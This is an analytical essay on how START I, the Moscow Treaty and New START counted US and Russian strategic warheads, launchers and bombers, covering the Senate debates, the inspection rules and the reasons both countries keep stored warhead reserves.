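In July 2009, the American strategic force counted as 5,916 warheads under START I, while the State Department reported 2,126 operationally deployed warheads. The table combines these figures with others from the Congressional Research Service.

| Force | What counts | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| American force of July 2009 | Warheads attributed under START I | 5,916 |
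| The same force | As above, but with every weapon that B-52 and B-2 bombers could carry | More than 7,000 |
| The same force | Operationally deployed warheads | 2,126 |
| Force planned for START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect | Warheads counted under START II | 3,456 |
| Force planned for the Moscow Treaty | Operationally deployed warheads | 2,200 |
| The same planned force | As above, plus what converted submarines, submarines in overhaul and bombers on conventional duty could carry | Nearly 4,000 |

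The two official figures for 2009 differ by 3,790 warheads. About a quarter of the difference is 1,023 warheads that START I counted but the United States could not have fired, because the missiles, submarines and bombers assigned to carry them had already left nuclear service. The Air Force had retired its 50 Peacekeeper missiles by September 2005 but left the silos standing, so START I still counted eight warheads for each missile, or 400. The four converted submarines still had their tubes, so the treaty counted 96 missiles with six warheads each, or 576. The other 47 warheads came from B-1 bombers that no longer had a nuclear role.

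Crews had removed most of the other 2,767 warheads from missiles still in service. This changed the forces themselves, so the lower figure more accurately describes what they could fire that day. But the missiles could still carry the larger number, and the treaty did not require the United States to get rid of the removed warheads.

The submarine plans show how much a counting rule alone can reduce the total. Under START II, the United States planned to put five warheads on each missile of 14 submarines, for a total of 1,680. Under the Moscow Treaty, it still planned to have 14 submarines but would count only 12, because two would be in overhaul at any one time. With up to four warheads on each missile, those 12 would count as up to 1,152 warheads, at least 528 fewer than under START II. Leaving two submarines out of the count accounts for 240 of that reduction and required no warheads to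 be removed. The other 288 came from taking one warhead off each missile on the remaining 12 submarines.

Over a few years the United States could use all 14 of its missile submarines, but its treaty count never included more than 12 because it left out those in dry dock. The reason for leaving them out was that a submarine in dry dock can't fire its missiles. But each one would eventually return to sea, and another would take its place in the dock.

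The change for bombers was even larger. START II would have counted every weapon a bomber was equipped to carry, whereas the American definition counted the weapons at the bomber's base, so the total no longer depended on the number of bombers. When Congress told the Air Force to keep 76 B-52s instead of the 56 it had asked for, the Congressional Research Service left its estimate of about 500 counted cruise missiles unchanged.

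The same exclusions explain how a force counted as 2,200 warheads could also have nearly 4,000. The four converted submarines could have carried nearly 800, and the two in overhaul account for another 192 at four per missile. That leaves roughly 800 for the bombers on conventional duty. None of these weapons would have put the United States over the treaty's limit, because it had decided what the limit covered.

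### The Senate debate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee began its hearings in July 2002, and several members wanted to know why the United States needed to keep warheads it had decided not to deploy. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld (2002), in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee regarding the Moscow Treaty*, gave three situations in which it might redeploy them. A deployed type of warhead might prove unsafe or unreliable. World politics might change suddenly, as it had many times in his life. Or another country might try to "sprint" towards parity with the United States.

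He added that the United States had not built a nuclear weapon for a decade and would need most of another decade to start again, while Russia still had working production lines. He said that destroying all the removed warheads under those conditions would be "simply mindless". He also rejected the idea of irreversible cuts, arguing that a country with enough time and money can reverse any reduction.

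This last argument is true but doesn't settle much, because arms control treaties are largely about how much time a reversal would take. By Rumsfeld's own account, the United States would need years to replace a warhead it had destroyed. Boese (2002) reported in *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty* that the administration planned to keep up to 2,400 of the removed warheads, the "responsive force" of the 2001 review, ready to return within weeks, months or at most three years. Rumsfeld also claimed that Russia could easily build a larger number of new warheads in the time the United States would need to redeploy its old ones. But later in the same hearing he told senators that he did not think the government knew how many warheads Russia could build in a year.

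Powell similarly pointed out that no earlier treaty had required either side to destroy warheads, and he expected both to dismantle the ones they didn't need because storage is expensive. He was largely right about the American stockpile. In June 2004 the administration announced a plan to cut it by almost half by 2012, and it did so by 2007, according to the Arms Control Association. But the treaty would also have allowed the United States to keep those warheads.

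Joseph Biden, the committee's chairman, supported the treaty but disputed the comparison with earlier ones. He said the earlier treaties had not required the destruction of warheads but had required the destruction of launchers, which left no launcher for a removed warhead to go back on. The new treaty allowed the launcher to stay in place after its warhead was removed. He recalled that critics of the earlier treaties had warned that Russia would hide warheads in garages and barns and then reload them. One of those critics was John Bolton, who had since become a principal negotiator of the Moscow Treaty.

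Biden's question raised much the same issue as Russia's second proposal. Powell replied that the United States was taking some launchers out of service and had decided on its own cuts without regard to what Russia kept. When Biden suggested that the country might hold 4,000 warheads in reserve, Powell said the figure was much lower. The total, including deployed warheads, would be about 4,600. Subtracting the 2,200 deployed warheads leaves the 2,400 that Boese reported. Biden asked whether the treaty would permit more than that, and Powell answered that it would allow "as many warheads as you want". Senator John Kerry, adding up the deployed, reserve and short-range weapons, said there was "a certain fiction" in the lower number.

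In written questions, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee raised two milder measures, both with precedents in START I. One was to fit downloaded missiles with a new platform that had fewer places for warheads. The other was for each side to store its removed warheads at an agreed distance from the missiles and bombers that would carry them. Both measures would have slowed an upload without requiring the destruction of any warheads. Powell rejected the first as costly and restrictive, and he said it was not in the American interest to limit what could be done with stored warheads. The administration wanted to keep the option of redeploying warheads without a treaty slowing it down.

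Some senators worried less about redeployment than about theft. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had helped to create the American programme for securing Soviet weapons, described visiting a Russian vault where each warhead had a card giving its service history. He thought the treaty would send more warheads to such vaults without providing money to guard or dismantle them. Russia's proposal to destroy delivery vehicles would not have addressed this concern, because the warheads would still have gone into the vaults.

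In *Charles Curtis testifies before the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee*, Curtis, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said that the treaty did not limit "force size" and limited only operationally deployed forces. He wanted both governments to publish their plans for reductions, set milestones and agree on ways to monitor each other. He also pointed out that the American definition, by describing the permitted weapons as "operationally deployed", implied that thousands of them would stay on high alert until at least 2012. He urged Bush to stand down the forces due for reduction at once, as Bush's father had done in 1991.

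Curtis, however, was closer to the administration than to its critics on dismantlement. He thought the two countries would eventually have to limit their total forces, but that an agreement to dismantle warheads would strain the available technology and the rules on secrecy. The difference between Russia's working factories and America's closed ones made such an agreement even harder. He ranked dismantlement below securing Russia's short-range weapons and reducing alert levels, and recommended that the Senate approve the treaty.

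The Senate approved ratification of the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 on 6 March 2003. It required the president to report each year on the reductions but did not change the treaty's treatment of stored warheads. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 2003.

### No inspections and no interim limits

The Moscow Treaty set no schedule for the reductions. Powell confirmed that either side could increase its forces before the deadline, as long as it met the limit on 31 December 2012. The treaty was due to expire the same day, so unless the two sides extended it, its only limit would apply for one day.

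Either side could also withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. START I had required six months' notice and a statement that "extraordinary events" had put the country's supreme interests at risk. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States had first asked for a notice period of 45 days and for the right to exceed the limit temporarily without withdrawing. The United States did not need that right, because the treaty set no limit before its final day.

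The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked what would stop a country from giving notice of withdrawal on 30 September 2012 and avoiding the reductions. Powell thought this implausible because both sides would have started reducing long before then. The United States was already within the limit in mid-2009, more than three years early, with 2,126 operationally deployed warheads, which supports his view. No one could test the limit at the deadline, because New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, nearly two years before it.

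The treaty had no verification rules of its own. In his message to the U.S. Senate (2002), Bush wrote that the two countries no longer needed to "narrowly regulate every step" they took. The administration expected to learn enough from START I's inspections, which would continue until December 2009. But START I inspectors could confirm only that a missile had no more warheads than that treaty attributed to it. When Russian inspectors examined a Trident missile, the US Navy covered its re-entry vehicles with a shield that had eight spaces, so the inspectors could see that there were no more than eight warheads but couldn't tell whether there were only four. According to press reports, American intelligence agencies told the administration that Russia might be able to deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection.

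Boese noticed that Powell and Rumsfeld gave different accounts of why the treaty had no better verification. Powell said in his prepared testimony that the administration had not sought any new verification measures. Eight days later, Rumsfeld told the same committee that the administration had raised the subject repeatedly. In later written answers, Powell said the two sides had discussed some measures early on but dropped them after agreeing that each could make its reductions in its own way. This is probably the best explanation, because an inspector cannot check a total without knowing what it includes, and Russia had never said what it would count.

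Article III set up a Bilateral Implementation Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year, but gave it no agenda. Shortly after the signing, General Yuri Baluyevskiy, first deputy chief of the Russian General Staff, said that the issue of stored warheads was still open and that the commission could take it up. The United States did not agree, and the commission never discussed it. The commission rarely met, in part because the treaty had so few rules that the two sides had little to argue about. A separate working group on the transparency of offensive weapons met four times, the last in January 2005, before the two governments disbanded it.

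## New START: 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers of either kind

New START kept the Moscow Treaty's idea of counting the warheads that were really on missiles, but it gave both countries the same definition and let inspectors check the results. It also brought back limits on missiles, bombers and launchers. Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (the full title runs on for another dozen words) set three limits for each side:

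- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads, made up of those on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed bomber;
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Both countries had to meet these limits by 5 February 2018. Within them, each could choose its own mix of forces, because New START did not include START I's separate ceilings on heavy and mobile missiles.

### How a third limit joined the first two

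Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed in April 2009 to replace START I. The Bush administration had already given Russia a draft in October 2008. Its limits were only slightly lower than the Moscow Treaty's, and Russian officials considered it extremely weak, according to Semenov (2021), in *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, a study from the PIR Center in Moscow. The Bush administration had also refused to limit launchers, which had been Russia's main grievance since 2002. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, lists this refusal among the Russian concerns that Obama's officials set out to address.

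At a summit in Moscow in July 2009, the two presidents agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675 for the warhead limit and 500 to 1,100 for the delivery vehicle limit, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The wider range for delivery vehicles spanned the two sides' proposals, 500 from Russia and 1,100 from the United States. Leaked American cables show that by November the United States was ready to accept 800. The presidents apparently had to step in again to bring the figure down to 700.

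Each side's proposal suited its own forces. In February 2011, when the treaty entered into force, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 521, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A limit of 500 would have required Russia to cut 21 and the United States to cut 382.

The third limit came later in the talks. The Department of Defense writes only that the two sides "agreed to pursue" it. Semenov, who worked from the leaked cables, calls it one of the Russian delegation's major accomplishments. Semenov's account seems likely, because Russia had been trying since 2002 to stop the United States from keeping spare launchers for its stored warheads.

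The new counting rules also made a third limit more necessary. START I had counted empty silos as full, but New START counted a silo as deployed only while it held a missile. With only the first two limits, a country could have emptied a few hundred silos to get below 700, and no limit would have covered those silos. The final numbers look like a compromise, with 700 for what was deployed and 800, the number the United States had been ready to accept, for everything, deployed or not.

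### What "deployed" meant for each item

The table simplifies the definitions in the treaty's Protocol, following the US government's commentary for the Senate, *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

| Item | Deployed if it | Nondeployed if it |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launcher | Contains an ICBM, and is not for testing or training or at a space-launch site | Is empty, is for testing or training, or is at a space-launch site |
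| SLBM launcher | Contains an SLBM, is on a submarine that has entered the water, and is not for testing or training | Is empty, or is for testing or training |
| ICBM or SLBM | Is in a deployed launcher | Is anywhere else |
| Heavy bomber with equipment for nuclear weapons | Is neither a test aircraft nor at a repair or production plant | Is a test aircraft, or is at a repair or production plant |
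| Warhead | Is a re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile | (The treaty had no such category) |

A missile took its status from its launcher, so a working missile in a test silo was nondeployed even if it was ready to fly. A few things were in neither category and counted toward no limit, including bombers equipped only for conventional weapons and "soft-site" launchers, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos.

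The treaty counted a re-entry vehicle as a warhead whether it carried a nuclear or a conventional explosive. Russian negotiators had worried that the United States would put conventional warheads on some of its missiles and later swap them for nuclear ones. Because both kinds counted toward the limit, the United States would gain nothing from such a swap. Inspectors also did not have to tell the two apart, which, as Pifer notes, would have required much more intrusive inspections.

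New START would have counted 100 deployed missiles, 100 warheads and 110 launchers in the first section's invented arsenal. The owner would have had to declare the 20 spare missiles, but no limit would have applied to them. The 300 stored warheads would not have appeared in either the declarations or the counts.

### Five objects and how they counted

A Minuteman III silo holding a missile with one warhead added one to each of the three totals. If a crew lifted the missile out, even for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became nondeployed, and the United States had five days to notify Russia. The totals for delivery vehicles and warheads each fell by one, but the total for launchers did not change.

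To remove the silo from that last total, its owner had to destroy or disable it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the options. The owner could dig the silo out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six, as under START I, or simply fill it with rubble and gravel. The owner could also devise its own method. It might then have to demonstrate the method to the other side, which had no right to reject it.

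American submarines unload their missiles before a long overhaul. In Pifer's example of a submarine with 24 tubes, all 24 left the total for deployed delivery vehicles but stayed in the total for launchers until the submarine was ready to reload its missiles. Under the Moscow Treaty, the same submarine would have dropped out of the American count altogether.

A spare missile didn't count toward any of the three limits, but its owner had to declare its serial number and location to the other side. The owner also had to keep it at a type of site listed in Article IV, such as a storage site, repair plant or test range. Moving it between sites could take no more than 30 days. The owner had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch. These rules covered more missiles than those of START I, which had recorded serial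 numbers only for mobile missiles. But New START dropped the earlier treaty's cap on the number of spares and its minimum distances between spares and launchers.

A warhead stopped counting toward the limit as soon as a crew took it off a deployed missile. The treaty did not give it a serial number or require its owner to report where it went. The Arms Control Association notes that START I had not tracked or limited such warheads either. A warhead also left the count if it stayed on a missile that went into a warehouse, because the missile was no longer deployed.

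A nuclear bomber at its base counted as one deployed delivery vehicle and one deployed warhead, however many weapons it had aboard. It also counted as one toward the limit of 800, which covered both deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Sending it to a repair plant removed it from the two deployed totals, but it still counted toward the 800. Visiting another airfield did not change any of the totals. American bombers waiting for conversion or elimination at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona counted as deployed until the work was finished.

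### Why the empty launcher counted

A country needs a launcher, a missile and at least one warhead to deploy another ballistic missile. According to the American commentary, the limit of 800 was meant to make breakout harder by restricting the launchers and bombers available for deployment. Launchers were the easiest of the three to check. After inspections stopped, the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, judged that each side could probably still monitor the limits of 700 and 800 with its own satellites, but expected the warhead limit to be harder to monitor.

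Limiting launchers made a limit on spare missiles less important, as it had for silo missiles under START I. However many spares a country stored, it could have no more than 800 launchers and bombers in all, only 100 more than it was allowed to deploy.

American officials also worried less about hidden stocks of mobile missiles than they had in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year, while Russia was adding fewer than ten. The United States had also counted mobile missiles in and out of the Russian force for 15 years under START I. It still wanted to keep its monitors at the Votkinsk plant, but Russia refused, and without them a cap on spare missiles would have been harder to verify.

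Requiring the two sides to declare their spare missiles was a less demanding substitute for capping them. A missile at an undeclared site, or at a different site from the one listed in the database, would have been a violation no matter how many missiles that side had in total. START I's rules on location had the same advantage over its numerical cap.

The case for leaving spare missiles uncapped does not apply to stored warheads, because a spare missile needs an empty launcher, while a stored warhead can go onto any deployed missile with room for it. The limit of 800 launchers therefore did little to stop a country from adding warheads to its deployed missiles. Pifer, who supported the treaty, wrote in 2010 that the United States could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months, which he saw as a useful hedge against Russian cheating. Semenov is right that the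 launcher limit reduced the potential for breakout, but it dealt with the slower kind, in which a country loads spare missiles into empty launchers.

Stored warheads were outside the talks almost from the start. The presidents' statement of April 2009 defined the subject of the talks as "strategic offensive arms", which the Congressional Research Service takes to exclude stockpiles of nondeployed weapons. Still, according to the leaked cables, American negotiators offered in late 2009 to let Russia monitor the perimeters of two warhead storage sites if American monitors could stay at Votkinsk. The perimeter monitoring might have given Russia some warning if warheads were being loaded onto submarines in large numbers. The final treaty included neither measure, and the American commentary left nondeployed warheads to future negotiations.

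### How inspectors checked the load on a missile

Each side declared its total of deployed warheads and updated it every six months. The other side never counted them all. Its inspectors checked the declarations by sampling, in what the treaty called Type One inspections.

Inspectors could visit a base for ICBMs, submarines or bombers at short notice up to ten times a year. The hosts first gave them a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it for them to count the re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover these to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were. The eight-space shield that the US Navy had used under START I on Trident missiles would not have met this rule. If the hosts said an object on the missile was a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could use a radiation detector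 to confirm that it was not nuclear.

The number had to match the list exactly, whereas START I only required it to stay within a maximum. The hosts also had to provide the list before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, so they had to commit to a figure for every missile.

Inspecting a sample of missiles was much more likely to catch large violations, which matter most, than small ones. Suppose the owner of the invented arsenal secretly puts three extra warheads on each of ten of its 100 missiles, and that inspectors can choose any of the 100 each time. One inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and ten inspections have about a 65 percent chance. If the owner overloads only one missile, ten inspections have slightly less than a 10 percent chance of finding it, but the owner has gained only three warheads.

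Inspections could not prevent an upload, since a country could legally add warheads to a missile the day after an inspection as long as its total stayed within 1,550. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried one warhead, but they learned little about how quickly the country could increase that to three.

Each side could also make eight Type Two inspections a year at sites that held only nondeployed items, such as storage sites, repair plants and test ranges. Inspectors there could read the serial numbers of spare missiles and confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted the items it said it had. Neither Type One nor Type Two inspections were for counting warheads in storage. The Congressional Research Service considered the treaty's 18 annual inspections roughly equivalent to START I's 28, because a Type One inspection combined two of the older kinds.

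### One warhead per bomber

Both countries normally kept their bombers unloaded, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The American commentary describes the figure of one per bomber as a balance between that fact and the bombers' ability to deliver weapons stored at or near their bases. It also argues that bombers deserve a discount because they are too slow to be useful in a first strike. Pifer calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary", which is fair, since a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons.

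According to Semenov, the United States wanted to count the real number of bomber weapons and verify it at storage facilities, but Russian negotiators refused because of the technical difficulties and the cost. So the talks came fairly close to counting some stored warheads, and the rule of counting one warhead per bomber was partly a way to avoid this.

The rule made the reduction from the Moscow Treaty look larger than it was. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the United States had 2,152 deployed warheads in 2010, including 500 weapons for 94 nuclear bombers. Under New START, those bombers counted as 94 warheads, which lowered the total by 406 without anyone moving a weapon. The new limit of 1,550 was 650 below the Moscow Treaty's limit of 2,200, so for the United States the change in counting equaled more than 60 percent of the difference.

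Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, complained in April 2010 on his site, the New Paradigms Forum, that the rules could be met without any cuts. This was an exaggeration for the United States, whose total under the new rules would have been about 1,746 warheads, so it still had to remove nearly 200. But Ford was right about Russia, which declared 1,537 warheads in February 2011, already within the limit.

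### How the limit of 800 shaped the two forces

When New START entered into force, the United States had 1,124 launchers and bombers and had to cut 324. It began with those that no longer had a nuclear role. The Air Force planned to fill 100 empty silos with gravel. Fifty had held Peacekeeper missiles, and the other 50 had held Minuteman IIIs until 2008. The Navy's four converted submarines also left the count. The United States had to exhibit each one to Russian inspectors, who could make up to six further checks over the life of the treaty. The B-1 bombers left the count after a similar exhibition.

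The rest of the reduction affected forces still in use. Under a plan the Pentagon released in April 2014, the United States would deploy 400 ICBMs, 240 SLBMs and 60 bombers, 700 in all. It could then keep 100 nondeployed launchers and bombers, and it chose 50 empty silos, four test silos, the 40 tubes of two submarines in overhaul and six bombers.

The 50 silos were separate from the 100 that the Air Force planned to fill. Several members of Congress wanted to keep all 450 Minuteman III silos, even if some were empty. They objected in 2013 when the Pentagon asked for money to study the environmental effects of destroying silos, and Congress restricted the funds. The 2014 plan kept all 450. The Air Force took the missiles out of 50 silos but left them usable, which the treaty allowed as long as those silos counted towards the 800.

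The Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of 14 submarines. START I had required a country to cut the whole missile section out of a submarine before its tubes stopped counting. New START required a country to remove only the tube's hatch, the surrounding outer structure and, if the tube had one, the gas generator that ejects the missile. An agreed statement in the Protocol allowed disabled and working tubes on the same submarine, after a one-time exhibition to show the other side how they differed.

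These choices depended on one another. With all 24 tubes on each submarine, the Navy would have had 336 tubes. Adding the 454 silos and 66 bombers would have brought the total to 856, which was 56 over the limit. Disabling 56 tubes reduced it to 800. If the Navy had kept those tubes, the United States would still have been six over the limit after destroying all 50 empty silos.

The Air Force also converted many of its B-52s to carry only conventional weapons. The number of B-52s that counted under the treaty fell from 76 in 2010 to 46 in February 2018. To convert a bomber, workers could alter either its weapons bays and external attachments or its launching equipment so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. As with silos, the owner could also devise another method, and the other side could not veto it.

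The Congressional Research Service breaks down the American declaration for 1 March 2021 by type. The nondeployed column in this table is the Service's totals minus its deployed figures.

| American forces, 1 March 2021 | Deployed | Nondeployed | Total | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III silos | 399 | 55 | 454 | 399 |
| Trident tubes | 206 | 74 | 280 | 912 |
| B-52 bombers | 35 | 12 | 47 | 35 |
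| B-2 bombers | 11 | 8 | 19 | 11 |
| All | 651 | 149 | 800 | 1,357 |
| Treaty limit | 700 | None | 800 | 1,550 |

The United States was 49 below the limit on deployed delivery vehicles and 193 below the limit on deployed warheads, but it had reached the limit of 800 deployed and nondeployed launchers. The 55 nondeployed silos were the 50 empty ones, the four for testing, and one whose missile was probably out for maintenance. Two submarines in overhaul would account for 40 of the 74 empty tubes. Each Minuteman III carried one warhead, and the Tridents carried an average of 4.4 each.

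Russia published only totals. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* lists 526 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,474 warheads, and 761 deployed and nondeployed launchers and bombers for Russia on 1 March 2022. Russia was therefore well below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers, but it had 235 nondeployed launchers and bombers, more than the United States had a year earlier.

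Of the treaty's three limits, the one that Semenov credits to Russian negotiators was the only one that Russia had to make cuts to meet. Russia declared 865 launchers and bombers in February 2011. In *The New START Treaty*, her testimony as chief American negotiator, Gottemoeller (2010) had told senators to expect cuts, because Russia still had inactive submarines and ICBM launchers that it would need to eliminate. By September 2020, Russia's total of launchers and bombers had fallen to 764. Its deployed missiles and bombers fell only from 521 to 510, so almost all of the reduction came from launchers and bombers that were not deployed.

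### The dispute over reloads and trains

Ford objected mainly to what the limit of 800 left out. He first pointed out that it covered launchers but not missiles, so a country could own any number of spare ICBMs, each carrying as many warheads as would fit. He described a Russian SS-25 launcher travelling with a reload vehicle and several armed spares, none of which would count toward any limit. The United States could not reload its silos this way without Russia noticing, so he thought the gap favoured Russia.

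Ford was right that the treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but his convoy would have broken its rules on where they could be kept. Article IV allowed nondeployed missiles only at listed kinds of site or in transit between them, not on patrol with a launcher. The Arms Control Association adds that the two sides agreed to prohibit systems designed for rapid reload. The Congressional Research Service also doubted that Russian crews could reload in the field during a nuclear war, since they had never practised it. Ford's point is stronger if a country is willing to break the treaty, because New START did not keep START I's cap on spare mobile missiles.

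His second objection was to the Protocol's definition of a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" under it. A railway car, unlike a truck, is not self-propelled because it needs a locomotive. Ford concluded that an empty launcher on a railway car would not count towards the 800, and that even one with a missile in it might escape all three limits. Russia could then build any number of rail launchers, store missiles and warheads for them, and be only hours away from breakout. The concern was realistic because the Soviet Union had already deployed SS-24 missiles on railway cars.

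The State Department replied that the treaty did cover rail launchers. The Protocol defined an ICBM launcher as any "device intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM", and a railway car with that equipment would qualify. If it held a missile, it would be a deployed launcher. The department explained that the treaty did not mention trains because neither country still had missiles on them. The missiles would also be subject to inspections and data exchanges, whatever they were launched from.

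The State Department had the better argument. Ford reasoned that a launcher that moved but did not meet the definition of a mobile launcher must fall outside the treaty, but a narrow definition of one kind of launcher does not limit the general category. He also wrote that the Protocol never defined a nondeployed ICBM launcher, although he had quoted the definition earlier in his article. That definition covered any ICBM launcher, other than a soft-site launcher, that did not contain a deployed ICBM, and an empty launcher on a railway car fits it.

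The wording left practical questions open, such as how inspectors would check a missile train and how a country would eliminate one. The Congressional Research Service expected that if either country put missiles on trains again, the two sides would settle these questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled disputes under New START.

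## The American and Russian reserves: what the treaties caused and what they only allowed

No treaty has limited the warheads that the United States and Russia keep in storage. When New START expired in February 2026, the United States had about 1,930 of them and Russia about 2,604, and each country had more warheads stored than deployed. START I and its successors counted warheads only while they were deployed, and some evidence, mostly from the United States in the 1990s, suggests that this rule contributed to the reserves. But the United States made its steepest cuts when no treaty required them, and most of Russia's reserve consists of shorter-range warheads that the treaties would not have counted even if deployed.

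### "Lead but hedge"

American policy on reserves after the Cold War began with the Nuclear Posture Review that President Bill Clinton approved on 18 September 1994. Its theme was "lead but hedge". The United States would lead other countries by reducing its forces to the level in START II, which would have allowed each side 3,500 deployed warheads. It would hedge by keeping the means to increase its forces again. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (1995) justifies this policy on the grounds that Russia still had the only arsenal that could threaten American nuclear forces, and that a hard-line government in Moscow could restore that threat "literally overnight". Neither country had ratified START II, and some Soviet weapons were still in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

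The hedge required missiles with room for extra warheads, as well as the warheads themselves. The Pentagon planned to keep 14 submarines whose Trident missiles would carry fewer warheads than START I allowed, and about 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each. Stored warheads could be added to both types of missile.

In 1996 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals, estimated that the United States would have about 7,400 warheads in 2003. The public generally expected 3,500. The group's estimate included some 4,000 strategic warheads, counting spares, almost 1,000 nonstrategic ones and a hedge of about 2,400. It complained that the Pentagon had kept its plans for this "shadow stockpile" very secret.

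The military had pressed for the hedge for its own reasons. Kristensen (2004), in *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*, reconstructs the review from internal letters and memos. The review began with working groups under Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, but the armed services objected to the process and it collapsed by the early summer of 1994. Admiral Chiles, the head of Strategic Command, then had his advisory group write a six-page paper, and much of it appears to have gone into the final decision. The group wanted the United States to keep enough forces to match Russia's for as long as Russia's remained largely intact. It based this argument on what a hostile Russian government could do and did not rely on START's counting rules.

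### From the "responsive force" to the present reserve

The Bush administration's 2001 review renamed the hedge the "responsive force". At a Pentagon briefing in January 2002, defense official J.D. Crouch said that the United States would destroy some of the warheads it removed and keep others ready to return. According to the Arms Control Association, he added that the administration had made "no final decisions" on how many.

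The review also treated factories as a kind of reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, the administration wanted to modernise the laboratories and plants so that the country could respond to unexpected changes in its arsenal or in the world. But the plants were slow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Responsive Force* reports the targets that John Gordon, then head of the NNSA, gave Congress: fixing a fairly serious defect within a year, starting to make new components within about three years, and developing a completely new warhead in about five.

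The Obama administration hoped to rely more on the plants and less on storage, and in its 2010 review it expected that investing in the plants would allow a smaller reserve. In 2013, Obama issued guidance that sized the reserve mainly to cover technical failures, on the reasoning that the same warheads could also go onto missiles if another country became more threatening.

The basic policy has changed little since. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe the reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 as relatively consistent, and the stored warheads as a hedge against "technical or geopolitical surprises". They expect the United States to retire several hundred of these warheads before 2030.

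Officials have lately focused more on the geopolitical half of that phrase. In June 2024, Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control on the National Security Council staff, said the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the administration's guidance that year did not direct an increase.

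### A defective warhead and a hostile rival

A technical hedge is kept to replace deployed weapons that stop working, and a geopolitical hedge is kept to add to the deployed force. The two require different numbers of warheads, and only using the geopolitical hedge would raise the deployed number that a treaty limits.

Suppose that half of the 100 missiles in the first section's invented arsenal carry one type of warhead and half carry another, and that both types fit every missile. If either type fails, the owner needs 50 spares of the other to replace it. Insuring against both possibilities therefore takes 100 of the 300 stored warheads, 50 of each type, and using these spares never raises the deployed total above 100. The other 200 are useful only for putting more warheads on missiles.

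Having more types of warhead reduces the number of spares needed. With four types on 25 missiles each, 50 spares would be enough: 25 of one type to replace any of the other three, and 25 of a second type to replace the first. But the United States was reducing its number of types. The Department of Energy's *Maintaining Confidence in the Safety and Reliability* (1995) forecast that the strategic force would be down to about seven by 2003. Not all of them fit the same missiles, which further limited the choice of substitutes.

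Under a treaty limit of 100 deployed warheads, the owner could legally use the technical hedge at any time. It could use the other 200 only by breaking the treaty, leaving it or waiting for it to expire. The technical hedge is therefore much easier to justify to a treaty partner. But a spare kept in case of a defect can also be used to expand the deployed force, as Obama recognised in his 2013 guidance. A rival that learned of all 300 warheads could not tell which were kept for which purpose.

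### Tritium and the end of production

The stored warheads vary in readiness. The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) classes some as inactive, and these are kept at a depot without their tritium.

Keeping a warhead active is expensive because its tritium decays and has to be replaced. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5 percent of it is lost each year. A country that makes a warhead inactive can use the remaining tritium in another warhead, and doesn't have to replace it until the inactive warhead is needed again.

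The United States made no tritium between 1988 and 2003, by which time decay would have left only about 43 percent of its 1988 stock. The number of warheads in the stockpile fell from 23,205 to 10,027, also about 43 percent of the 1988 level, so tritium from retired and inactive warheads could supply the active ones. If the stockpile had stayed at its 1988 size, the country could not have kept all of it active for long.

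The end of warhead production probably mattered more to the decision to store weapons. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores, stopped production in 1989. The Natural Resources Defense Council dates the last new American warheads to mid-1990, slightly earlier than the Department of Defense does, and estimates that the country had made about 70,000 since 1945. For most of that period, the United States continually dismantled old warheads and used their material in new ones, and it could scrap a design because a replacement was coming.

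Once production ended, a government could not quickly replace a warhead it had destroyed. If it wanted to be able to enlarge its force within a few years, it had to store warheads. Stored and retired weapons also became a source of parts. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the new B61-12 and B61-13 bombs use modified nuclear components from the older B61-4 and B61-7.

In 1996 Russia was still making a small number of warheads for the SS-25, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council, while dismantling 2,000 to 2,500 old ones a year. Because it had working production lines, it had less need to store warheads in case of a defect or a change in American policy.

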